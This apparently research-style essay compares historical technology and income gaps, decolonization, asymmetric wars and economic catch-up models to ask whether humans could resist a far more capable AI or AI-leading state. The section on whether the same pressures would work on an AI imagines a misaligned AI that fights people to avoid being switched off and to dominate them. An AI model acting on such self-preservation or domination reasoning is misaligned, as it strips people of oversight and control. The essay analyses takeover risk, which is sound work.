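Hoffman concludes that the new weapons and the industry that supplied them widened the military gap between the states that had them and those that did not. He draws on the historian Daniel Headrick, who showed how steamboats, railways and better guns let Europeans use force in places that had long been out of their reach. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze and cut the canal that carried Beijing's food. Machine guns later gave Europeans a similar advantage on land. In 1893 a company force of 700 Europeans defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors in what is now Zimbabwe, and the Ndebele suffered more than 30 times as many casualties. The Ndebele had acquired modern rifles, but by then their opponents had machine guns.

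European states controlled, or had at some time controlled, about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The 1800 figure is uncertain because it depends on which territorial claims count as control. Hoffman's recalculation puts it between 36% and 51%, but even 51% would mean a very large expansion by 1914.

Weapons were only one cause of Britain's colonial conquests. Between 1823 and 1836, 97% of British soldiers sent to West Africa died or had to leave the army, mostly because of tropical disease. By 1909–13 the death rate was below 1%, thanks to quinine and other medical advances. An army with bad tactics could still lose to a much worse-armed enemy, as the British did to the Zulus at Isandlwana in 1879, and Britain never managed to hold Afghanistan.

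Competing also took more money and men. The great powers' military spending grew fivefold in real terms between 1816 and 1913, and in the First World War most of them fielded armies of nearly five million men or more, over 25 times the average for a great power in the eighteenth century. Europe's lead thus came to depend on the size of its armies and industries as well as the quality of its guns. A state that wanted to join the great powers could not just copy the newest weapons, because it also needed enough soldiers, railways and factories to use them on this scale. Hoffman thinks that by then only a country with an economy like that of the United States, or one as determined to industrialise as Japan, could have joined them.

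### Incomes since 1820

Income per head covers the whole economy, and economists have estimated it for many countries over two centuries, though the estimates for early years are often little more than educated guesses. The usual source is the series begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. By this kind of measure, even the leaders advanced slowly at first. Output per worker in Britain grew by only about 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1800, according to figures that Hoffman cites. In Maddison's estimates, British income per head grew by about 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1% a year from 1870 to 1913.

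Growth of only 1% a year opened a wide gap because most of the world was hardly growing. Maddison estimated that India grew by about a quarter of a percent a year over the same 93 years, and that China's income per head fell slightly. British income per head was roughly three times India's in 1820 and seven times in 1913. He put the ratio of income per head between the world's richest and poorest large regions at about 3 in 1820, 9 in 1913 and 15 in 1950.

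Even a small difference in growth rates can widen an income gap over time. British income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Britain had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali for the ratio to rise fivefold in some 220 years. Mali also got richer over that period. Its income per head has probably doubled or tripled, while Britain's has grown more than tenfold.

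The leader's growth then steadied. Since about 1870, income per head in the United States, which overtook Britain around 1900, has grown by close to 2% a year over most long periods, despite a deep depression and two world wars. Some followers grew much faster. Japanese income per head grew by about 8% a year between 1950 and 1973 and rose from a fifth of the American level to more than two-thirds. South Korea was at about a tenth of the American level in 1960 and is now at about two-thirds. China was at about a twentieth in 1978, when it began its market reforms, and is now above a quarter. Its income per head grew by around 8% a year over the first four decades of reform on official figures, and by a point or two less on sceptical estimates.

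Japan, South Korea and China are exceptions, as the successful military followers were. The ratio of GDP per person between Maddison's richest and poorest regions fell a little between 1950 and 1973, to about 13, and then rose to about 19 by 1998. Most of sub-Saharan Africa lost ground while East Asia gained it. Japan never fully caught up. It reached about four-fifths of the American level around 1990 and has since fallen below two-thirds.

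In the history of incomes and weapons, some gaps closed and others grew, sometimes in the same decades. Between 1870 and 1913, Germany gained on Britain, the United States overtook Britain, and India fell further behind. The gap between industrial countries and the rest widened when the leaders' growth rose from almost nothing to 1% a year or more and most followers' growth did not rise with it. Some gaps closed after 1950, when the leader's growth rate was stable and a few followers grew three or four times as fast.

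The United States grew faster after 1950 than Britain had in the nineteenth century, so slow growth in the leading country does not by itself explain why the gaps closed. Japan gained on the United States by growing faster still. In the years of Japan's fastest growth, American income per head grew by about 2.5% a year, yet the ratio of American to Japanese income per head halved about every 13 years.

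## Did colonized peoples have to catch up before foreign rule ended?

Most did not. Europe's colonies mostly became independent between 1945 and 1975, while their rulers were still far richer and better armed. In 1925, 97 of today's independent countries were European colonies, according to Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies*. Voronoi's *Charting the Historical Prevalence of European Overseas Colonies*, which reprints the same series for selected years, shows 82 in 1950 and none in 2000. The series uses present-day borders and covers only eight European powers, according to Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* (2023), so it omits Korea under Japan, for example.

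The income gap between ruler and colony had often grown by the time the rulers left. By Maddison's estimates, British income per head was seven times India's in 1913 and about 11 times India's in 1950, three years after India's independence. Dutch income per head went from about 4.5 to about 7 times Indonesia's over the same period. In 1960, when Nigeria and the Belgian Congo became independent, Britain's income per head was roughly ten times Nigeria's, and Belgium's was roughly nine times the Congo's.

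The military gap was at least as wide. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and gave up Algeria in 1962. The Congo's army of about 25,000 men had no Congolese officers at independence. Foreign rule ended in these countries without the decades of catch-up that Japan or South Korea went through, though they were still not equal to their former rulers, and many kept depending on them for trade, loans and sometimes troops.

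### What pushed the rulers out

The Second World War did much to weaken European colonial rule. Japan drove the British and the Dutch out of most of South-East Asia in 1941–42, and by the time the Dutch returned to Indonesia, nationalists had declared a republic. Britain ended the war owing India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies and had to borrow from the United States to pay for its own imports.

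Empires also depended on the people they ruled. In the 1930s about a thousand senior officials governed more than 300 million people in British India, and a growing share of them were Indian. Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did most of the work, and Indian taxpayers paid for it. A strike, a tax boycott or a mutiny therefore threatened the government largely regardless of who had better weapons. When Indian sailors mutinied in Bombay in February 1946, British ministers had good reason to doubt that they could rely on the rest of the forces for long.

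Opposition at home ended some of the longest colonial wars. France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria in the late 1950s and had broken up most of the guerrilla units inside the country by 1960. It left anyway, after the war had brought down the Fourth Republic and French voters had approved self-determination for Algeria in a referendum. Portugal's dictatorship could ignore voters, but in 1974 army officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew it, and Angola and Mozambique became independent the next year.

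Rival powers made empires harder to keep. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed colonial rule, and the United Nations gave opponents of empire a platform, as The Map as History's *Accelerated decolonization after 1945* describes. American threats to cut off aid helped persuade the Dutch to leave Indonesia in 1949. China supplied much of the artillery that Vietnamese forces used to defeat the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, so in that case the weaker side did close part of the gap in weapons.

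Even so, decolonization was violent on the whole, according to Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017), which estimates that about 15 million people fled or were expelled in the partition of India.

In some places the rulers never left. In the United States, Canada and Australia, settlers took the land, brought or hired their own labour and soon outnumbered the original inhabitants, who have never regained control. The settlers did not need indigenous workers or taxes, and they regarded the country as home. Algeria's European settlers, about a million among some ten million people, made France slower to leave, but they were too few to run the country without Algerians.

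### Why strong states lose small wars

Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained the defeats in Algeria and Vietnam by what each side had at stake. A great power's survival does not depend on a distant war, so the war competes with its other goals for money, lives and political attention. If victory does not come quickly, impatient voters or rival members of the elite force the government to withdraw. The weaker side is fighting for its existence and will bear much greater losses.

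Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, thinks this is only part of the answer, since strong states often persuade themselves that a minor war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that its empire depended on India, and India on the sea route past the Cape. Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will. Weak sides usually do this through guerrilla warfare, and strong sides by bombing or attacking civilians.

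He tested this on wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's power, measured as population multiplied by armed forces. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger won 76% of the time. When one fought directly and the other indirectly, the weaker won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted an average of 4.9 years, compared with 2.7 when the approaches matched. The United States had more than 50 times North Vietnam's power in 1965, even after he halved the American total to allow for commitments elsewhere. American troops won nearly all the pitched battles, so North Vietnam put more of its effort into guerrilla war in the South, and the Americans withdrew in 1973.

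The table shows how often the stronger side won in each half-century. These figures come from Arreguín-Toft's book, as reproduced in a French Ministry of Defence reading note, *Fiche de lecture* (2013). The last column comes from his earlier 2001 article, which used a slightly smaller set of wars.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88% | 6% |
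| 1850–99 | 78 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 49% | 22% |

Strategy explains only a small part of this decline. If the stronger side had always won 76% of the wars with matching approaches and 37% of the others, the shift in the last column would have lowered its overall success rate from about 74% to 67%. It actually fell from 88% to 49%, so wars of the same type must also have become harder to win. The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which may exaggerate the recent losses. Its measure of power also leaves out technology, so the results show that small countries can beat big ones but are weaker evidence that countries with old weapons can beat countries with new ones.

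A larger study by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson points the same way. Across 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, they found that governments and occupiers won roughly four in five before the First World War, but only about two in five after it. They blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and got much of their food from the people around them, so they got to know them. Modern soldiers travel in vehicles, carry their own supplies and know little about the locals. They can't tell insurgents from bystanders or aim rewards and punishments at the right people, and their mistakes create new enemies. If this is right, the stronger army's technical progress made it worse at holding territory, and a widening gap could have helped the weaker side.

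Their explanation is more doubtful than the decline itself. It rests partly on a comparison of two American divisions in Iraq, and critics point out that some mechanised divisions there adapted well and some light ones badly. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie, an American infantry officer, describes his research with Jacob Walden, which linked mechanised units in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 to fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, perhaps because crews behind armour had more time to decide whether to shoot. In the city of Ramadi, a brigade built around tanks faced nearly 100 attacks a day when it arrived in 2006. It cleared the insurgents with armour, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more foot patrols, and the violence fell steadily over nine months.

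One war can't overturn a two-century pattern, but Ramadi suggests that how an army uses its machines matters more than how many it has. MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) traces the decline to colonial rule rather than to the occupiers' army or the insurgents' weapons and motivation. Yuri Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely than other governments to defeat them, though the result depends partly on how strictly one defines success. His finding weakens the case that voters are the main reason strong states give up.

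### A cost threshold in place of parity

These wars suggest that the weaker side needs only enough capability to make the stronger side decide that staying isn't worthwhile, rather than enough to match it. If that threshold is fixed, the stronger side's growth doesn't affect when the weaker side reaches it. Suppose the stronger side's capability is 100, the weaker side's is 20 and grows by 7% a year, and the threshold is 40. The weaker side reaches the threshold in about ten years, even if the stronger side grows by 8% a year and the capability ratio rises from 5 to 5.5.

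But the threshold may rise as the leader improves, because better technology also makes occupation cheaper. A simple way to write this is

*T* = *T*₀ × (*L* / *L*₀)ᵃ

where *L* is the leader's capability, *T* is the threshold, *L*₀ and *T*₀ are their starting values, and *a* measures how strongly the threshold depends on the leader. When *a* is 0, the threshold is fixed. When *a* is 1, it rises in step with the leader, and the follower has to narrow the ratio just as it would to reach parity. In between, the follower gets there only if its growth rate is higher than about *a* times the leader's.

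If *a* is one half and the leader grows at 8%, the follower in the example needs about 24 years instead of ten. If the leader grows at 20%, the threshold rises by about 9.5% a year and the follower never reaches it. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising without limit and *a* is above 0, the threshold eventually moves out of reach of a follower growing at a constant rate, unless the follower has already crossed it. The argument that weak peoples won without parity therefore supports the hopeful view of AI under a widening gap only if *a* is close to 0.

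By the time of decolonization, colonies had become better organised, with mass parties, unions and newspapers. But the rulers' debts, their voters and the superpowers had also reduced the pressure needed to make the rulers leave. Many colonies gained independence partly because of this lower threshold.

It could also rise quickly when the stronger side stopped holding back. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, a population that supports them and an enemy that will not destroy either. In 1900 the Boer commanders decided to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and won the war. Russia struggled for decades against the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, who attacked from the forests of Chechnya. It cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and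 ended the resistance in 1859. Such violence was part of a wider pattern. MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, examined 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and argues that colonial powers had their own strategic, normative and institutional incentives to harm civilians.

### Would the same pressures work on an AI?

All these studies concern human rulers, so their implications for AI are inferences rather than findings. The table gives a plausible reading for a state that leads in AI and for a misaligned AI system.

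| Pressure on past rulers | On a state that leads in AI | On an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of their own soldiers | Weaker, if machines do the fighting | None, though it could lose hardware it values |
| Need for local workers and taxes | Weaker as automation spreads | Strong at first, until machines can do the work |
| Opposition at home | Strong in a democracy, weak if the government has automated its army and police | None, unless other AI systems act against it |
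| Rival great powers | Strong while rivals can still threaten it | Depends on AI systems that people still control |
| Reluctance to kill civilians | Depends on the government | Depends on its goals |

Mack's argument about what each side has at stake could fail altogether for an AI system. France could survive losing Algeria. An AI that expects people to switch it off if they regain control would be fighting for its survival, as the Algerians were, and it would have no home country to withdraw to. It would be more like the settlers in Australia than the officials in India. An AI that wanted little from people and had no reason to fear them might leave them alone, but it would also have had little reason to dominate them.

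AI might also remove the information problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. Insurgents survive by being hard to tell apart from their neighbours, and a ruler with AI could search phone records, camera footage and payments for everyone in a country at little cost. Better surveillance would raise the threshold directly, so *a* could be well above 0. The weaker side could also use AI to plan attacks or guide cheap drones, and nobody knows which side would gain more. But the ruler would probably control the networks and data centres.

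At the start, people's strongest leverage seems to be AI's dependence on their labour. Today's AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs that human workers provide, so a strike or sabotage could hurt even a system unaffected by public opinion. That leverage lasts only until robots can build and maintain the power stations, chip factories and mines.

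## What decides whether a technology gap closes, holds or widens?

A weaker side that cannot deter domination has to narrow the gap. In economists' models of how technology spreads, its chances depend on how fast the frontier advances, how fast it copies and how much it invents. The models differ on whether copying gets easier or harder as the follower falls further behind. If copying gets easier, the gap eventually stops widening, but if it gets harder, the gap can widen without limit.

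### A follower that closes part of the gap each year

The standard model began as an explanation of why education pays. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up new methods earlier. They argued that these farmers could judge the advice in farm journals and from seed companies, while less educated farmers prudently waited to see whether a method worked for their friends. Education would then speed up the spread of new technology, a benefit that would disappear if technology stopped changing.

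Nelson and Phelps wrote the idea down in two ways. In the simpler one, practice follows knowledge with a fixed delay, so farmers today use whatever was the best available method, say, 35 years ago. They found this unsatisfactory, because people adopt very profitable techniques sooner than marginal ones. In the version they preferred, the follower closes a constant share of the gap each year:

yearly gain in *F* = *c* × (*L* − *F*)

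Here *L* is the frontier, *F* is the follower's level and *c* is the share. Nelson and Phelps defined the frontier as the level that technology in use would reach if new ideas spread instantly. Later economists used the leading country's level instead.

Suppose that *L* is 100, *F* is 50 and *c* is 0.02. The follower gains 2% of the 50 points that separate them, which is one point, or 2% of its own level. If the frontier also grows by 2% a year, the ratio stays at 2. A follower at 25 would gain 1.5 points, or 6% of its level, and move closer. A follower at 80 would gain 0.4 points, or 0.5%, and slip back. The ratio stops changing when both sides grow at the same percentage rate *g*, which happens when *c* × (*L* − *F*) / *F* = *g*. Rearranged, this gives

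*L* / *F* = 1 + *g* / *c*

So a follower that only copies never catches up with a moving frontier, but it doesn't keep falling further behind either. The time lag is how long the frontier takes to grow by that ratio, or ln(1 + *g*/*c*) / *g*. The table keeps *c* at 0.02 and changes only *g*, the frontier's growth rate.

| Frontier's growth | Frontier doubles every | Ratio settles at | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
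| 0.1% a year | 700 years | 1.05 | 49 years |
| 1% a year | 70 years | 1.5 | 41 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 2 | 35 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 6 | 18 years |
| *g* = 0.69 | 1 year | 36 | 5 years |
| *g* = 2.08 | 4 months | 105 | 2.2 years |

The top row is roughly the pace of pre-industrial economies, and the third is that of the United States since 1870. The bottom row is hypothetical and assumes a frontier that multiplies eightfold every year. As the frontier speeds up, the time lag shrinks from half a century to about two years, while the ratio rises from almost nothing to 105. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern in the history of technology, where adoption lags shortened outside the West while the gap in intensity of use widened.

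The ratio would quickly reach its new level. Suppose a follower has settled at half the frontier's level, 35 years behind, and the frontier suddenly starts doubling every four months. The frontier's level is about 14 times the follower's after one year, 59 times after two years and 96 times after three. After two years, however, the time lag has fallen to just under two years, so someone who watched only the lag would think the follower had nearly caught up.

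The ratio depends on *g* divided by *c*, so faster invention raises it only if copying speeds up by less. If *c* rose by the same factor as *g*, the ratio would stay at 2 and the lag would fall to four months. The model does not determine whether AI would speed up copying as much as invention.

A *c* of 0.02 is reasonable for a fairly successful follower. In the model, a country away from its settled position moves towards it at about *c* + *g* a year. The 4% convergence that Comin and colleagues measured would match a *c* of 0.02 if the frontier grew by 2% a year, though they measured the use of particular technologies rather than overall capability. Other countries copied far more slowly. India's income per head was a seventh of Britain's in 1913 and had been growing by about a quarter of a percent a year. If all of that growth came from copying, and if income is a fair stand-in for technology,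 India's *c* was about 0.0004. Colonial governments kept technical education from most Indians, so *c* partly reflects what the leader allows.

Nelson and Phelps also showed that skill at copying is worth more when technology moves faster. When the frontier grows 2% a year, a follower that doubles its *c* from 0.02 to 0.04 rises from 50% of the frontier's level to 67%. When the frontier doubles every four months, the same improvement doubles the follower's level, but only from about 1% of the frontier's to about 2%.

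### Does falling behind make copying easier?

In the Nelson–Phelps model, the further behind a follower is, the faster it grows. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, trace this idea to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Marx had written that the industrial countries show the others their own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. He argued that once industrialisation began in a backward country, it often went differently and faster. A latecomer could borrow from a large stock of existing techniques and build modern plants straight away. Britain had paid for its industry by accumulating capital gradually, while Germany used large banks and Russia used the state. Russian industry grew by about 8% a year in the 1890s.

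Gerschenkron's claim covers countries where industrialisation had already started, and backwardness alone does not start it. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Russia, Austria-Hungary and Spain were slow to take up technologies that Britain and the United States had adopted. They argue that rulers may block a profitable technology if they expect to lose political power because of it. The lecture notes *Gerschenkron's Theory of Economics Backwardness* observe that Gerschenkron never clearly defined backwardness, which makes it hard to test whether more of it means faster growth.

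Acemoglu and colleagues keep the advantage of backwardness in their current version of the theory. In their model, weak schools, bad management, scarce credit or technology designed for richer countries all leave a country further behind, but it still grows as fast as the frontier in the long run. If it grew more slowly, it would eventually fall so far behind that adopting foreign techniques would become easy, and its growth would pick up. If it grew faster, it would run out of techniques to borrow. They note that the distribution of income across countries has been largely stable since the 1950s, with only a small increase in spread, as the model implies. But the model assumes that backwardness helps, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

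Taken literally, the Nelson–Phelps formula also predicts implausibly fast growth for countries far behind the leader. China's income per head was about a twentieth of the American level in 1978. With *c* at 0.02, it should have grown by 38% a year, but it grew by about 8% on official figures. China's *c* may have been lower, or the advantage of backwardness may stop increasing once the gap is large enough.

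Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, developed that possibility. They first added the follower's own innovation rate, *i*, to the Nelson–Phelps model:

growth rate of *F* = *i* + *c* × (*L*/*F* − 1)

The ratio now settles at 1 + (*g* − *i*)/*c*, so a country that invents something itself ends up closer to the leader. They then compared this with a version in which distance makes copying harder:

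growth rate of *F* = *i* + *c* × (1 − *F*/*L*)

The two formulas give similar results when the follower is close behind the leader. With *c* at 0.02, copying adds 2 percentage points to the annual growth of a follower at half the leader's level in the original formula and 1 point in the revised one. At a hundredth of the leader's level, it adds 198 points in the original formula but just under 2 in the revised one, where copying can never add more than *c*.

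Because of this limit, the follower keeps pace only if *i* + *c* is greater than *g*, in which case the ratio settles at *c* / (*c* + *i* − *g*). If the follower's own innovation rate is 1% and *c* is 2%, the ratio settles at 2 when the leader grows by 2% a year, at 4 when it grows by 2.5%, and at 20 when it grows by 2.9%. Above 3%, the follower falls behind without limit. If the leader grows by 4% a year, the ratio eventually doubles every 70 years. If the leader doubles every four months, the ratio also doubles about every four months.

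At exactly 3%, the follower still slowly loses ground. The 2002 draft states that the follower's relative position would not change, but the equation implies that the ratio rises by *c* each year, so it would take 50 years to go from 2 to 3.

Benhabib and Spiegel derive both versions from the cost of copying. In an earlier model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, which works like the Nelson–Phelps formula, a country far behind can copy the easiest techniques almost for free, and copying becomes more expensive as it gets closer to the leader. If even the easiest technique has a minimum cost to copy, the model gives the revised formula instead, and a country that cannot afford enough copying falls behind. That minimum could be the cost of training engineers, or of adapting a machine designed for a country with expensive labour and cheap capital. Japan could copy the matchlock almost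 for free, but later faced a minimum cost when copying the steel battleship.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions by fitting a formula that includes both to productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. One parameter equals −1 if distance makes copying easier, as in Nelson–Phelps, and 1 if distance makes copying harder. Their main estimate of it was 2.3, which favours the second version, though the margin of error was wide. They let *i* and *c* depend on schooling, and calculated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for the country to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

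This confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because they calculated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth. They could calculate it only after dropping a constant from the equation, because including the constant made the estimate for countries' own innovation slightly negative. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimate of the key parameter stayed close to 1 but became too imprecise to settle the question. Schooling could also be a proxy for other things, such as stable government. When they controlled for climate, life expectancy, openness to trade and similar conditions, the effect of schooling on catch-up remained, but its separate effect on a country's own innovation was no longer statistically significant.

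By 1995 the schooling a country needed to catch up in productivity had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Benhabib and Spiegel concluded that most of the world was not permanently trapped, at least in productivity. Incomes could still fail to converge, because a country also has to attract investment.

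This reassurance applies to a frontier that moves at the American pace. In their formula, a country can cross the threshold in the wrong direction without getting any worse at inventing or copying, because the leader speeds up. In the Nelson–Phelps formula, the same acceleration produces a larger but stable ratio. The choice of formula matters little at 2% growth, where most countries keep pace under either, but it matters much more when the frontier moves quickly, and there is no historical data on such frontiers to decide between them.

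Stokey (2012), in *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, derived a similar split from a different mechanism. In her model, technology flows in freely from abroad, but each country has to build up its own skills to use it. Depending on its policies and where it starts, a country either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a low level of technology that does not depend on the frontier. For a stagnating country, the ratio of frontier technology to its own grows at the same rate as the frontier.

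### When the growth rate itself keeps rising

All these models assume that the frontier grows at a constant percentage rate. The simplest case of accelerating growth is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks steadily towards zero and, as Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) puts it, the curve "shoots to infinity at some specific point". If *T* is that date and *t* is the current one, capability is proportional to

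1 / (*T* − *t*)

With ten years left, capability grows by 10% a year and takes five years to double. With five years left, it grows by 20% and takes two and a half years. With one year left, it grows at a rate of 100% a year and doubles in six months.

A follower that stays *s* years behind has the capability that the leader had when there were *s* more years left, or 1 / (*T* − *t* + *s*). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

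1 + *s* / (*T* − *t*)

The ratio rises even though the follower stays the same number of years behind, which would not happen under constant growth. The table shows this for a follower ten years behind, and its last column gives the lag that would keep the ratio at 2.

| Years left until *T* | Leader's growth rate | Ratio with a ten-year lag | Lag that would keep the ratio at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
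| 20 | 5% a year | 1.5 | 20 years |
| 10 | 10% a year | 2 | 10 years |
| 5 | 20% a year | 3 | 5 years |
| 1 | 100% a year | 11 | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 1,000% a year | 101 | 5 weeks |

To hold its position, the follower must cut its lag in proportion to the leader's doubling time. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags fell by 4.3 years for each decade of later invention. A follower that started the last decade before *T* ten years behind and cut its lag at that pace would still be about six years behind with one year left. The ratio would then be about 7, more than three times what it was at the start of the decade. If the lag had stayed at ten years, the ratio would be 11.

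The formula has to fail before *T*, and the final ratio depends on how close to *T* growth gets before it stops accelerating. If growth stops accelerating ten years before *T* and holds at 10% a year, the final ratio for a follower with a constant ten-year lag is about 2.7. If it stops accelerating one year before *T*, the final ratio is in the tens of thousands, because the follower is ten years behind a leader growing at 100% a year.

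### Has growth ever accelerated like this?

Kremer (1993) argues in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that world population long decided whether technology gaps closed, held or widened. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and a larger population has more potential inventors, so its technology improves faster. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population therefore sped up the growth of technology, which in turn sped up the growth of population. Population's growth rate should then have been proportional to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

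Kremer used population estimates that go back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already extended the same curve and concluded, presumably in jest, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

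Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and Kremer's model explains why. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and beyond a certain income people have fewer children. Extra output then no longer produces extra inventors, so the feedback loop between population and technology ends.

Much of the evidence for the long acceleration comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), whose figures for early periods are weak. McEvedy and Jones joked that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer knew the numbers were rough, but he argued that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it, since an estimate that is too low in one period makes growth afterwards look too high.

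But Guinnane (2023) shows that the mistakes are not random. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, and they rounded heavily, so statistical results that rely on their figures are unreliable. If compilers assign more people to places they think were advanced, a link between population and technology is partly built into the data.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. A commenter on the essay objected that Garfinkel's test was too strict, because growth accelerates without limit even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with output. The commenter estimated that since 10,000 BC, each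 doubling of world output had raised its growth rate by a little under 50%. *A note on historical economic growth*, from Cold Takes, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

If growth jumped once, from near zero to about 2% a year, the Nelson–Phelps table describes the result, and the ratio between leaders and followers should have risen to a new level and stopped there. If a feedback loop drove growth, the ratio would have kept rising while the loop ran. The income data since 1870 look more like a single jump, at least for the leading country, whose growth has been steady.

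### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test depends much less on exact numbers. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Almost no technology could spread between them, so in the terms used above *c* was close to zero for more than 11,000 years. If larger populations invent faster, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with more advanced technology. Nobody knows the starting populations, so Kremer assumed that population density was the same everywhere and used land area instead.

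| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 | not calculated |

Among these regions, the larger ones had more advanced technology in 1500. The Old World had ocean-going ships and guns. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. If size and technology were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

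Tasmania's people advanced slowly and even stopped making bone tools. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Discover article by the geographer Jared Diamond that Kremer relied on, describes their isolation as the longest known in human history. In *How to Get Rich*, Diamond says that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania and about 200 on Flinders Island, and that their rafts became waterlogged and sank after about a dozen hours, too soon to reach the mainland. The people of Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

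Kremer's evidence would have limits even with better population figures. It covers five regions, which differed in much besides size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and Diamond later made this the centre of his explanation for Eurasia's lead. Kremer counted sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, though there was very little contact across the Sahara. His model also predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the actual density.

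The model is also so sensitive that raising its fitted constant by 1% would make it predict an infinite Old World population before 1500. The population densities for small places are uncertain too. Nineteenth-century colonists' estimates of the number of Tasmanians ranged from 2,000 to 20,000, and the higher figure would make Tasmania about ten times as densely populated as Australia, which would upset the ranking by density. The ranking by technology would not change, and it is the more reliable part of the test.

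As long as ideas can spread between countries, even very slowly, a country's own population does not determine its technological progress. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, despite having fewer people, because Belgium can use technology from everywhere and has the skills and institutions to do so. Diamond makes the broader claim that every human society except isolated Tasmania got most of its technology from outside. This is a reason to expect followers in contact with a leader to do better than Tasmania did, even if they invent little themselves.

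Contact did not always help the people who had been isolated. Rising seas separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind technologically. It caught up after immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, but ancient DNA indicates that the farmers largely replaced the hunter-gatherers they met. The Spaniards brought Old World technology to the Americas, but they conquered the Aztecs too quickly for them to master it.

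## Does AI progress speed up its own further progress?

Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology ended when richer people began to have fewer children. AI could start a similar loop, because a company whose AI can do research can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so some feedback exists, but it is much less clear whether it is strong enough to make progress accelerate. Fast progress doesn't settle this, because a technology that keeps doubling every four months is growing exponentially, but its growth rate isn't rising.

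The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term differently. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

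### From better software to more research

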